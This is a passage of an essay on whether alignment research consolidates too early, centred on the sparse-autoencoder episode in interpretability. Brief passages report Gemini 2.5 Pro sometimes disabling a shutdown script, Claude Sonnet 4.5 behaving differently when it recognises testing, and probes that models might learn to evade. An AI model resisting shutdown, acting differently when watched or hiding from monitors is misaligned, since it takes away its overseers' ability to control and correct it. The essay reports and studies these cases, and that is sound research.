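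Sharing results seems to help agents. The share of the sycophancy gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1% when Chen and colleagues removed the forum, and from 29.4% to 20.7% when they removed the literature survey. These are single runs, and the complete system's score differed between the two comparisons by about as much as the forum seemed to add. If the effect is real, agents may "stack" better than Soares's researchers did, perhaps because each agent could read and extend the others' code. But the agents were all working towards the same score, and research leads with different intuitions don't have a shared goal like that.

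Computing costs could still favour a few large agendas. In Chen and colleagues' study, 150 attempts of 30 minutes took about 75 GPU-hours, which a small group can afford. But they warn that more serious failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and that each method might then need many long runs. If one attempt took 100 GPUs for a week, 150 attempts would take about 2.5 million GPU-hours. Few organisations could afford to test methods on that scale, even if agents made it easy to think of them.

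## How could early consolidation lock in a wrong paradigm?

Researchers who stay with one agenda for years come to take its assumptions for granted. This helps them work quickly if the assumptions are true, but it makes false ones very hard to drop.

Thomas Kuhn's account of how sciences develop makes this worry more precise. In a new field, people disagree about theories and even about which facts matter, so they collect observations more or less at random. Eventually most of them adopt one paradigm and use it to solve puzzles, which Kuhn called normal science. Researchers deal with a few of the results that don't fit by making small adjustments, but other anomalies accumulate until people start to debate the field's basic assumptions, which Kuhn called a crisis. If somebody then finds a paradigm that handles the anomalies better, the field gradually moves to it and normal science resumes.

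On this account, a field can benefit even from a paradigm it later abandons, because people who share a theory know what to expect and notice when a result contradicts it. Lock-in occurs later, if anomalies accumulate and the field still keeps the paradigm.

### How a field gets stuck

The process probably starts with training. Newcomers tend to learn the leading approach because it has the most mentors, tutorials and free tools. Interpretability has been especially attractive to junior researchers, who can start with little computing power and get quick feedback on their experiments. Some of these newcomers later review papers and advise funders, and even when acting in good faith, they naturally judge other people's work by the standards they learned. For example, a reviewer who expects every paper to report how well a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations may mark down a method that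 isn't designed to reconstruct them. Researchers pursuing rival approaches then find it harder to publish and hire. They produce fewer results, which seems to confirm that their approaches were less promising.

The damage from early consolidation depends on whether the field is growing. Suppose 60 people work on one approach and 40 on its rival, and newcomers choose between them in proportion to the square of each group's size. The larger group then attracts 69% of newcomers in the first year and a higher share in later years. If the field grows by 20% a year and nobody leaves, the larger group's share of the field rises from 60% to 82% in ten years, but the rival still grows from 40 people to about 113. If the field stays at 100 people, with a fifth of each group leaving every year and newcomers replacing them, the rival shrinks to 14 people over the same period.

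Arb Research estimates that alignment has been growing at around 20% a year, so its smaller agendas could lose much of their share of the field without losing people. This makes lock-in less likely than it would be in a field with a fixed budget. Lock-in would become a more serious danger if growth stopped, or if people began leaving the smaller agendas for the dominant ones.

### Can researchers agree too quickly?

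A field might also get stuck because its members share results too readily. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) models this, using the history of stomach ulcer research as motivation. In the first half of the twentieth century, some researchers blamed ulcers on acid and others on bacteria, but most then gave up on the bacterial explanation. The received view, which *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) re-examines, is that they did so mainly because a large study by Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, suggested that no bacteria could be found in the human stomach. But the bacterial explanation was correct, and Barry Marshall and Robin Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for discovering the bacterium responsible.

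*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor 2017) explains the simplest version of Zollman's model using the example of doctors choosing between two drugs. The old drug works 50% of the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors know only that its success rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence that the new drug is better. In every round, each doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug she thinks is better, then uses her own results and those of her contacts to update her confidence by Bayes's rule.

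A batch of results with *s* successes and *f* failures for the new drug multiplies the odds that it is better by

(0.501 / 0.499)^(s − f)

Suppose a doctor has 480 successes and 520 failures with the new drug. This multiplies the odds in its favor by about 0.85, so a doctor who was 52% confident in it is now only 48% confident and goes back to the old one. A batch at least this unlucky comes up about one time in ten.

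The old drug's results give no information about the new one, so if every doctor's confidence in the new drug falls below 50%, nobody tries it again and the mistake is permanent. This can easily happen when everyone sees every result, because a few unlucky early batches can discourage the whole group at once. If the doctors instead form a ring, in which each sees only two neighbours' results, some will miss the unlucky batches, carry on with the new drug, and later persuade the others. Zollman found that sparser networks learned more slowly but were more likely to settle on the better option.

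In the 2010 version (online in 2009), he argued more generally that a community needs transient diversity, meaning its members should hold different views long enough to test the options and then converge. Either limiting what members learn from each other or giving them extreme initial beliefs can achieve this, but a community with both never converges.

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model under a much wider range of conditions, with at least 10,000 simulations for each. They found that sparse networks helped only when the problem was difficult, which meant a small group, small batches of data and two nearly equal options. With ten doctors and batches of 1,000, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points if the new drug worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. Larger groups also gained little from sparse networks. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original drugs,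 a fully connected group settled on the better drug in 99.12% of simulations and a ring did so in all of them, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

More communication improves the outcome in some related models, including one whose agents regularly try the option they think is worse and another with biased agents who only want to persuade the others. Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that less communication could benefit real communities, but that their results should make people less confident that it regularly does. The benefit also appears mainly where a mistake does little harm. In Zollman's original example, a group that wrongly keeps the old drug loses one success in every thousand patients.

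Alignment looks like one of the difficult cases. Many agendas are small, their measures are noisy, and two approaches may look equally good today even if only one will work on future systems, so the wrong choice could do a lot of harm. The model also leaves out what may be alignment's worst problem, which is that researchers mostly see results on proxy tasks, while the doctors always find out whether a patient recovers. If those proxy results consistently favour the wrong approach, they will mislead researchers however slowly they spread.

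### What happens after a leading scientist dies

It is difficult to tell what a dominant approach has kept out, because work that nobody did leaves no record. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) looked for it indirectly in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, whose title refers to Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active researchers, defined 3,076 subfields from the subjects of their recent papers, and compared these with 31,142 similar subfields associated with eminent scientists who had not died.

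After a scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Within about five years, the increase had offset the decline. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ended up in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter didn't rise. Most of the additional papers came from researchers who had done little or no earlier work in the subfield. These papers drew on newer research and mostly did not build on the dead scientist's work.

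So these scientists had apparently been discouraging other people's good work, but few of them could have done it by blocking grants or papers. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on US National Institutes of Health grant review panels, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. In line with this, outsiders' papers increased by about 13% after the death of a scientist in the more cited half, compared with about 4% for the less cited half. Azoulay and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that fewer outsiders came in when a subfield had united around narrow methods, or when the dead scientist's close collaborators could influence funding and publication.

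This is probably the best evidence that concentration around a leader can do harm, but it doesn't show that the leaders were wrong. The outsiders mostly worked on the same mainstream topics, and their papers did not radically change what the subfield believed. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the results to sciences with a different structure, since most life scientists work in small, fairly independent subfields. Alignment may be similar. Many of its agendas began with one well-known founder, and a student with a different idea could easily hesitate to compete with the founder for mentors and funding.

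The dispute over Alzheimer's disease concerns a whole field's emphasis on the amyloid hypothesis, which holds that the disease begins when protein fragments called amyloid-beta build up in the brain. This idea has guided much of the research since the 1990s, but for many years drugs aimed at amyloid failed to help patients. Critics say that scientists who wanted to study other causes, such as infection or inflammation, struggled to get grants because reviewers believed the hypothesis. Defenders reply that the evidence justified the emphasis, since rare inherited mutations that affect amyloid can cause the disease unusually early. They can also point to newer drugs such as lecanemab, which clear amyloid and modestly slow patients' decline.

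Both sides could be right, since amyloid may well play a part in Alzheimer's and still have received too much of the money. The benefit of the new drugs is small enough that the disease could have other causes too, but nobody knows what the neglected ideas would have produced with better funding. Lock-in would be hard to prove in alignment research for the same reason.

### Does alignment have a paradigm too early?

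In 2021, an alignment researcher considered two ways to give the whole field a paradigm and rejected both. The field could unite around a basic concept such as agency, in the hope that understanding it would make alignment easy. But a science's first paradigm often can't answer the questions that later seem most important, and replacing it can take decades. Alternatively, the field could settle what kind of AI it expects and what good behaviour means, and then look for solutions. That would give everyone a clear problem to work on, but it might be the wrong one, because researchers were still very unsure about both. The researcher instead proposed letting several paradigms coexist and asking people to state which kind of AI and which kind of good behaviour their work assumes.

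Another researcher replied that this was a mild attempt to give the field a paradigm, since fields can have one to a greater or lesser degree. The first researcher largely agreed. The second researcher also thought people were already fairly good at not committing to one approach too soon, and asked what anyone should do differently. That view was more reasonable in 2021 than it would have been in 2024, when much interpretability research was on SAEs.

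AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, thinks the field has committed too much to "a handful of consensus agendas". It argues that the range of plausible approaches is vast and mostly unexplored, so it funds many neglected ones in the hope that at least one will work. If 50 approaches each had an independent 2% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be 64%. The company also lends engineers, managers and computing power to researchers, much as FAR planned to do in 2022.

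AE Studio also argues that alignment methods will survive only if they make models more capable, because further improvement would otherwise remove them. If AE Studio chose all 50 approaches with this in mind, they would not be independent, and the 64% figure would be too high.

Its evidence that the field needs more approaches comes partly from a survey of about 125 alignment researchers, reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024). Respondents generally thought that the field was not on track to solve alignment and that current agendas covered the plausible approaches poorly. They were most excited about interpretability and evaluations (tests of what models can and will do) and least excited about theoretical work. Berg and colleagues, who work at AE Studio, suspect that people prefer interpretability and evaluations because progress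 there is quick, measurable and prestigious. They call these areas "something of a local optimum", meaning better than the nearby alternatives but not the best overall.

The company has an interest in this conclusion, and it recruited nearly all the respondents through a post on LessWrong. Its explanation for their preferences is also a guess. Still, the answers don't quite fit the usual account of lock-in, because researchers who had accepted a false paradigm would presumably believe it was working. As a group, these respondents favoured interpretability but doubted that the field would succeed. If Berg and colleagues are right about the reasons, researchers can crowd into an area without being convinced by it. Better arguments would then do little to change what they work on, and different funding or publishing standards might do more.

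### Interpretability's inherited paradigm

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Lee Sharkey (2025) argues that interpretability has had a paradigm from the start, though it has often been described as preparadigmatic. In his view, it took almost all its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of the mind through simple neural networks. Researchers in both fields assume that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and that several can share the same neurons. They also try to learn what a neuron does by finding what excites it most. Neuroscientists cool or burn parts of a brain to see what changes, and interpretability researchers delete parts of a network for the same reason. SAEs are a version of sparse coding, which researchers were using to study vision in the 1990s.

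If Sharkey is right, interpretability researchers committed to these assumptions before anyone compared them with alternatives. He also considers it unfortunate that the assumptions came from neuroscience, which has not made great progress in explaining how brains compute. That may be due to the difficulty of studying brains more than to flaws in the paradigm, since a researcher can read every weight in an artificial network but cannot easily measure the connections in a living brain.

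Within this paradigm, Sharkey describes two "waves". In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers showed that networks contained structure people could understand, often by studying single neurons. But many neurons responded to several unrelated things. In the second wave, which began in 2022, researchers explained this by superposition and used SAEs to look for directions instead of neurons. This solved the old problem but left new ones, and Sharkey thinks a crisis began in 2025, after experiments with SAEs on practical tasks gave mixed results.

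His own team is working on a possible replacement, parameter decomposition, which divides up a network's weights instead of its activations. If θ is the list of all the weights, the researchers look for components such that

θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃ + …

Each component should be as simple as possible, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input. If one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, researchers should be able to remove that component without changing the network's answers to questions about anything else. Sharkey calls these components mechanisms and thinks they, not features, are the basic units of a network.

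| Anomaly in work on SAEs | How parameter decomposition might explain it |
|---|---|
| Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature | A feature is a property of the input that activates a mechanism |
| Some features seem to need several dimensions, and nobody knows where one ends and the next begins | Some mechanisms have several dimensions, and the simplest description of the network shows their boundaries |
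| Features form geometric patterns that the theory does not predict | The patterns reflect what the network's mechanisms do with the features |
| Small dictionaries miss features, while large ones split them into narrower ones | Components must add up to the original weights, so none can go missing and researchers cannot keep splitting them indefinitely |
| Some representations seem to span several layers | A mechanism can include weights from several layers |

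These answers are only theoretical. Sharkey says that existing methods of parameter decomposition are not yet scalable or robust enough to show that they work in practice. He also has reasons to find his own team's approach promising. He describes the whole argument as "vague and handwavy", and adds that someone who saw interpretability as a branch of machine learning could fairly call it preparadigmatic.

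Some readers disagreed with him about the word "preparadigmatic". They use it for a field that has no satisfactory paradigm for the questions that matter most, and by that definition interpretability still qualifies. But the choice of word can affect what researchers do, because people who think they have no paradigm may simply try more ideas, while people who think they have inherited a bad one will look for particular assumptions to question.

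An example from another interpretability researcher shows how a shared standard can hide such an assumption. In the example, animals differ only in the length of their legs and tails, and there are three species. An SAE trained on a model of these animals might learn one feature for each species. People would find all three features easy to interpret, but the SAE would have missed the two variables that explain the differences. Many researchers judged SAEs by whether people could interpret their features, so they could repeatedly count this kind of failure as a success.

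### Has interpretability been able to change course?

Sharkey's history gives some reason for optimism. Interpretability moved from single neurons to SAEs and may now be changing its methods again, as some researchers try parameter decomposition and Google DeepMind's team moves towards more practical work. None of this required a generation of scientists to retire. Cameron Berg of AE Studio has conceded that Planck's remark probably shouldn't be taken literally if some past paradigm shifts were faster than generational turnover. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier studies found little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas.

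However, the first change took years. According to Sharkey, researchers had identified neurons with several meanings in deep networks by 2016, and the problem became prominent in 2018, but the field made little noticeable progress on it until 2022. Neuroscientists had known about similar neurons since perhaps 1998. The delay seems to have come from too little communication between fields, which is the opposite of the danger in Zollman's model. A four-year delay may be acceptable in most sciences, but it would use up much of the time available if very capable AI arrives soon.

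Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, points out that for Kuhn, a paradigm wins because it does better than its competitors on a few problems that the whole group considers urgent. He therefore advises researchers to find out which problems people with other approaches care about and solve those problems in their own way. Kwa thinks people have misunderstood what it takes to leave the preparadigmatic stage, with some believing that researchers should spend a lot of time explaining their ways of thinking to each other so that the field can eventually agree on one.

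This would make premature consolidation less likely, because an approach would have to impress people who did not already believe in it. Interpretable features might satisfy someone who works on SAEs, for instance, but a researcher working on control would probably want to know whether the features help catch a model that is trying to deceive its operators. But many of the problems alignment researchers consider most urgent concern systems that don't exist yet, so researchers may agree on a problem and still disagree about whether an experiment on today's models has solved any of it.

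### Committing in stages

To make an approach's position depend on its results, a funder can expand the work in stages, as Anthropic did with sparse autoencoders, and set a stopping rule before each expansion. For example, the funder might give an interpretability project two years to beat a linear probe at a task chosen by people outside the project. Without such a rule, the researchers could respond to every anomaly by asking for a little more time.

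A single failed test should rarely close an agenda completely. Suppose a sound approach passes a test 80% of the time and an unsound one passes 30% of the time. An approach that started with a 50% chance of being sound would have a 73% chance after passing and a 22% chance after failing. At 22%, it makes sense to move most people elsewhere but leave a few in case the test was wrong. The usual account of ulcer research is a warning against treating one large negative study as final. The test also has to suit the size of the team. An agenda that needs 60 people will probably fail any ambitious test with ten, so the funder should first ask for something smaller, such as a convincing result on a toy model.

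The people who stay with a rival approach also make it easier to change course later. Suppose the leading approach fails, its rival needs 30 trained people to make real progress, and each trained person can train one more a year. A group of three would take a little over three years to reach 30, while a group of 15 would take one. Keeping 12 extra people on the rival therefore saves more than two years and uses a tenth of the workforce in a field of 120. If a deadline were two years away, the field would have a working alternative in time only if it had kept the larger group.

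The reserve is most useful for approaches that people cannot learn quickly after leaving the main agenda, such as theoretical work that needs unfamiliar mathematics. Such work would also be the most likely to lose funding if specialists in the leading approach reviewed it, so a funder who wants to keep a reserve should find other reviewers.

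## What did the concentration on sparse autoencoders produce?

A stopping rule helps only if researchers run the test it depends on. Interpretability researchers worked on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for more than a year before many of them checked whether SAEs outperformed simpler methods on any practical task. The simpler methods usually did better. Critics of concentration can point out that much of the field backed a method that disappointed, while supporters can note that one of the field's leading teams found the problem in its own work and changed direction within 18 months.

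### Why so many groups took up SAEs

The SAE papers of autumn 2023 seemed to offer an automatic way to find the directions that represent simple concepts. The lack of such a method had held interpretability back. Many people also hoped that a good enough SAE would list every concept a model used, so that they could search the list for signs of deception. This plan, which supporters called enumerative safety, required SAEs that missed very few of the model's concepts.

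Personal influence and publicity also helped make sparse autoencoders popular. The interpretability researcher agarriga writes in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that much of the method's popularity was due to Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who was charismatic and mentored many enthusiastic young people. Anthropic also briefly let the public use the version of Claude that identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

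SAEs also gave newcomers a definite task, since anyone could try to lower the reconstruction error. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They listed many papers that lowered this error, made training more efficient or released large sets of SAEs. They cited only three in which SAEs had helped with a practical task, and they knew of only two in which SAEs had failed to help.

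Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, had complained about this gap in May 2024. Shortly before Anthropic published its results on Claude 3 Sonnet, he gave probabilities for ten things the paper might achieve. He thought it unlikely, for example, that Anthropic would use SAEs to find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as existing methods could. By his own count, the paper achieved three of the ten, the same three he had thought more likely than not.

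He then scored the paper, adding 1 − p for each prediction that came true and subtracting p for each that did not, where p was the probability he had given it. Three of the ten came true, so the total was 3 minus the sum of his probabilities, or −0.74. He had therefore expected about 3.7 successes, and the paper did slightly worse than a sceptic had forecast.

Casper wanted Anthropic to choose some changes to a model's behaviour in advance, and then test whether SAEs could make them as effectively as other methods could. He also worried that the company's interpretability research was becoming "safety washing", which makes a developer look more careful than it is. Some readers found this harsh, because outsiders could run many of the missing comparisons but could not have tested whether SAEs worked on a commercial model. This is a sensible division of labour, but it works only if outsiders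 run the comparisons.

### Google DeepMind's test

In March 2025, Lewis Smith, Sen Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the comparison that agarriga considers the turning point. Seven of the eight researchers had helped build Gemma Scope, the large public set of SAEs, so they had reason to hope the method would do well. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to make models understandable, they should already make some practical task easier.

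They chose the task of detecting, from a model's activations, whether a user was asking for something harmful. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on prompts unlike the training data. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activations, so it may learn accidental patterns that disappear in new data. A probe that uses only a few SAE features should have less opportunity to do this if those features correspond to real concepts such as violence.

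Smith and colleagues took harmful requests from one public dataset and ordinary instructions from another. To make the task harder, they attached jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests, and to other prompts they added an instruction that made the whole prompt innocent, such as a request to count the words. They trained the probes on some of these additions and kept others for the final test, which also used requests from different sources. The dataset had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind, and 3,850 unfamiliar examples for the final test.

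They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones.

The best single SAE feature did worse than the linear probe. Probes that used five or more features came close but usually still fell slightly short. These probes were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

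Google had trained Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model on general text, so to give SAEs a fair chance, the team trained them further on the model's own conversations. This helped, but not enough. The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's copy of the activations instead of the originals. Using the copy lowered the probe's score by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones (0.039 after the extra training). A fall from 0.999 to about 0.95 means that the probe ranks about one pair in 20 wrongly instead of one in 1,000. An SAE can therefore copy activations well enough for familiar data and still lose information that a monitor needs.

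SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated the two datasets seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without learning anything about harm. The researchers removed this and similar differences before the main comparison. That improved the data for the linear probe too, so the final scores probably understate how useful the SAEs were.

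Smith and colleagues decided to work on other things and speculated that the interpretability community was "somewhat over invested in SAEs". They did not think this one study justified the change by itself, but other groups had found similar problems, and the few clear successes mostly involved narrow tasks. They were unsure why the SAEs had fallen short. The model might have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the linear probe had combined many concepts, or it might have one that the SAEs had missed.

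### Other comparisons with simpler methods

Kantamneni and colleagues had published a broader test the month before. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page, and trained probes on two open models. In a large collection of SAEs, at least one could easily beat the alternatives on a given task by luck, so they chose methods using validation data and scored them on separate test data. For each task, they first chose the best of five standard methods, then repeated the procedure with SAE probes added to the choices.

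With plenty of data, the SAE probe was the best choice on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding it slightly lowered the average score. The researchers then tested harder conditions, with as few as two training examples in some tests and very unequal numbers of each answer in others. They also tried wrong labels, comparing one SAE probe directly with a standard probe. SAEs gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions, even though the procedure sometimes chose SAE probes for as many as 40 tasks when data was scarce or unbalanced.

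SAE probes also did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence, and the researchers then changed the language. The SAE probe used eight features, including one for living rooms but also one for objects used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the score by 0.024. So SAE probes, like ordinary probes, could learn accidental patterns, although their labelled features made some of these patterns easier to spot.

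The table below adds comparisons cited by Kantamneni, Smith and their colleagues, and in a later Google DeepMind article.

| Task | How SAEs compared |
|---|---|
| Detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts | Worse than a linear probe |
| 113 classification tasks | No average gain when added to five standard methods |
| Detecting deception | Worse than a linear probe |
| Separating different facts about places | Worse than ordinary neurons |
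| Removing knowledge of biological weapons | Less effective than existing methods |
| Detecting misuse of biology | Slightly better than a linear probe, though a more flexible probe may do as well |
| Detecting personal information | Better overall, but worse on English text alone |
| Stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) | Better when labelled data were scarce |
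| Finding faults in a dataset | Useful, but simpler methods found similar faults |

These results are less independent than they look. Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both the 113-task study and the study of harmful intent, and both studies used Gemma Scope. But other groups ran several of the remaining tests, so one team's choices can't easily explain all the failures.

### Was probing the wrong test?

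Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the test of harmful intent could not show what it was meant to show. Even if an SAE divided a model's activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, he would not expect a probe that used a few of those concepts to handle unfamiliar prompts much better than an ordinary probe. He thought the study had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and that there had never been a strong reason to expect that they would.

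Smith and colleagues had partly conceded this, writing that they were no longer sure even an ideal SAE should have won. But a member of the team replied to Marks that a narrow defeat would have been acceptable, and that the size of the gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. The objection weakens the study as evidence about whether SAEs find real concepts. It matters much less to a developer who wants to detect harmful requests with little compute, since the linear probe does that better either way.

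Marks also thought that some of these results should count against interpretability in general. A linear probe used only as a classifier does not explain anything, so when it beats an SAE, the task may never have needed an explanation. If he is right, researchers who leave SAEs for another way of explaining models may be making the same mistake.

Marks preferred tasks where nobody can collect the data that a probe needs. In one of his experiments, a classifier meant to identify people's professions from their biographies relied partly on gender. His group removed the SAE features related to gender without using any examples that separated gender from profession. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought, but he still expected SAEs to help when no list of words could isolate the problem. For instance,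 researchers may want to know whether a model is giving the answer it has worked out or the answer it expects a person to believe, which usually look the same from outside. One respondent questioned whether such cases would be common if researchers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

### How the team lost time in 2024

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had decided that its main mistake was how it had measured progress. For much of 2024, it had tried to improve the trade-off between sparsity (how few features an SAE uses at once) and reconstruction error. It found designs that improved it, but could not tell how small the error had to be before an SAE was useful for anything. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says he did not learn much in the first half of 2024.

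The team now recommends measuring progress with proxy tasks, chosen so that success would make researchers believe they were closer to their real goal. Lowering an SAE's reconstruction error fails this test. Extracting a secret goal that other researchers have trained into a model passes it, because the real goal is to discover what goals future models have.

Proxy tasks can mislead researchers too. The team gives the example of a lie detector that scores perfectly by catching models that write "I should lie now", but misses any model that lies more carefully. Reconstruction error had also started as a reasonable stand-in for something researchers could not measure directly. But researchers can try other methods on a practical task, so they find out early if their favourite method is unnecessary.

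The team also advises researchers to try the simplest methods first. In one of its studies, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused by instructions both to finish some maths problems and to allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they never needed to look at its activations.

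The Google DeepMind team still thinks SAEs are good at finding things nobody was looking for. In a project on why models invent facts, for example, researchers came across features that seemed to show whether a model recognised a person or thing. By changing these features, they could make the model invent an answer or say it didn't know something it did know. To build a probe for this concept, researchers would first have had to suspect that it existed. But the team thought such discoveries didn't justify the amount of work the field was putting into SAEs.

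### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

In Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers used both SAE features and steering vectors to weaken the model's awareness of being tested. Google DeepMind cites the audit as a case where a steering vector from one pair of prompts worked best, but Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports more mixed results.

The model had never misbehaved in 100 artificial scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. When the researchers suppressed directions related to testing, the misbehaviour rate rose to at most 8–9%. For most of the directions, it was between 1% and 5%, or zero. Suppressing ten randomly chosen SAE features produced no misbehaviour, so the effect was not simply due to disrupting the model. Suppressing the testing-related directions raised the rate from zero to a few percent on a second set of tests, about sabotaging research, but left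 it at zero on a third, about financial crime.

In longer simulated conversations, two directions stood out because each increased several kinds of bad behaviour: a steering vector for fictional as opposed to real scenarios, and an SAE feature for fake or suspicious content. SAEs also gave the researchers evidence about where the awareness came from. Tim Hua, who worked on a similar project, summarises the audit as showing that features related to testing became active more often over the model's later training. An auditor with only a steering vector would first have had to guess which concept to look for.

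The researchers did not design the audit to compare the two methods, and they did not apply all the directions at the same strength. The audit supports the claim that SAEs were unnecessary for suppressing a concept the researchers could already describe. But it is weak evidence that SAEs contributed nothing, because the SAE feature was among the most effective directions in the longer conversations and helped explain how the behaviour developed.

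### How many real features do SAEs find?

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features were known. They generated 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and combined about 20 at a time to make the activations. They then trained four types of SAE on these activations, giving each the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. They counted a feature as found if the SAE had learned a direction very close to it.

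When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four types of autoencoder found only 7–9% of the features, while the fourth, TopK, found 43%. Yet all four explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, so a researcher who looked only at reconstruction would have thought them equally good. When every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while another popular type found just three of the 3,200.

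The 7–9% figure sounds worse than it is, because the SAEs mostly found the most common features. With the frequencies used in the experiment, the most common 7–9% of features account for roughly 50–60% of the times a feature is active. This would be good enough for a rough summary of what a model is doing. But it would do little for enumerative safety, because a model might plan a deception only rarely, and the SAEs missed almost all the rare features.

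Korznikov and colleagues also compared SAEs trained on real models with versions whose learning they had partly restricted. In the most successful version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting point. This version nearly matched ordinary SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72), and it did equally well at editing facts.

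That result is weaker evidence against SAEs than it first appears. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 to its random start and 0.6 to a useful, unrelated direction, so these SAEs could still learn quite a lot. When the researchers kept the directions completely fixed, the share of variation explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. But the score for detecting concepts hardly changed, which suggests that a large enough dictionary will contain some useful features by chance.

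The researchers describe their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". This seems right, because an SAE may have found real concepts even if its scores cannot show that it has.

### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

The disappointment with SAEs led to a wider dispute about what interpretability is for. Google DeepMind's team gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal and then asked more researchers to join it in working on practical problems. It still wanted some people to pursue the ambitious goal, but admitted it was hard to tell whether too many were doing so.

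Four days after Nanda's talk, Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defended the attempt to understand networks fully. Gao, who works at OpenAI and had helped scale SAEs to GPT-4, compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A programmer can do this for hours while holding a false assumption that a proper debugger would expose at once. He also argues that people who understand why a method works can better predict whether it will work on a very different model.

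Gao thinks ambitious work has good ways to measure progress. One is to explain a behaviour by a small circuit, disable everything outside it, and check that the behaviour remains. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with over 1,500 channels across more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words). Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. However, the team trained new models that were simpler inside to do this, and Gao only guesses that the methods could be extended to existing models.

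A sceptical reader replied that no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind, and that a complete answer to even one question would have to rule out hidden structure in the rest of the model. The reader saw little difference between Gao's approach and the pragmatic one if Gao would settle for an approximate answer. Another reader thought the ambitious approach was worth keeping because practical methods have a limit. If developers use a probe's warnings to train a model, they may teach it to hide whatever the probe detects. A full explanation might let them correct the cause instead, though the reader thought this could need ten years of work or a lot of help from AI.

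The two camps disagree most clearly about what counts as progress. Gao wants better measures of how well researchers have explained a network, and admits that every method currently scores zero on the strictest ones. Google DeepMind wants to judge ambitious work by what it lets people do. The history of SAEs supports the second view, because reconstruction error, a measure internal to the method, kept improving while the practical benefits did not. Gao's tests are harder to satisfy, since a wrong circuit should fail when researchers disable the rest of the network. But a team could still spend years explaining behaviours that do not matter.

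A critic of the pragmatic approach described the opposite danger in 2026. Work on a model's activations is slow and expensive, but under this approach it has to compete on practical scores with methods that don't study activations. Projects that improve understanding without improving a score will then stop. The critic's example was a technique in which one language model describes another's activations in words. The technique may be useful, but it cannot show which part of an activation led to the description, and the description could include thoughts that the other model never had.

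Google DeepMind's partial answer is that a proxy task can test understanding. Researchers who think they have explained a behaviour can predict what a small change to the prompt will do, and then try it. This does not protect work that takes a long time to produce a prediction. The team suggests stopping an exploratory project after about two weeks to check for results, with at most one extension. Yet it praises Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which explored one question for a month or two before finding anything it could test. The team says Lindsey's group could work this way because of its excellent judgement and early access to new models, advantages that few academic groups have. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to both camps, argues that each has understood something important and missed something.

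### Would a more dispersed field have found out sooner?

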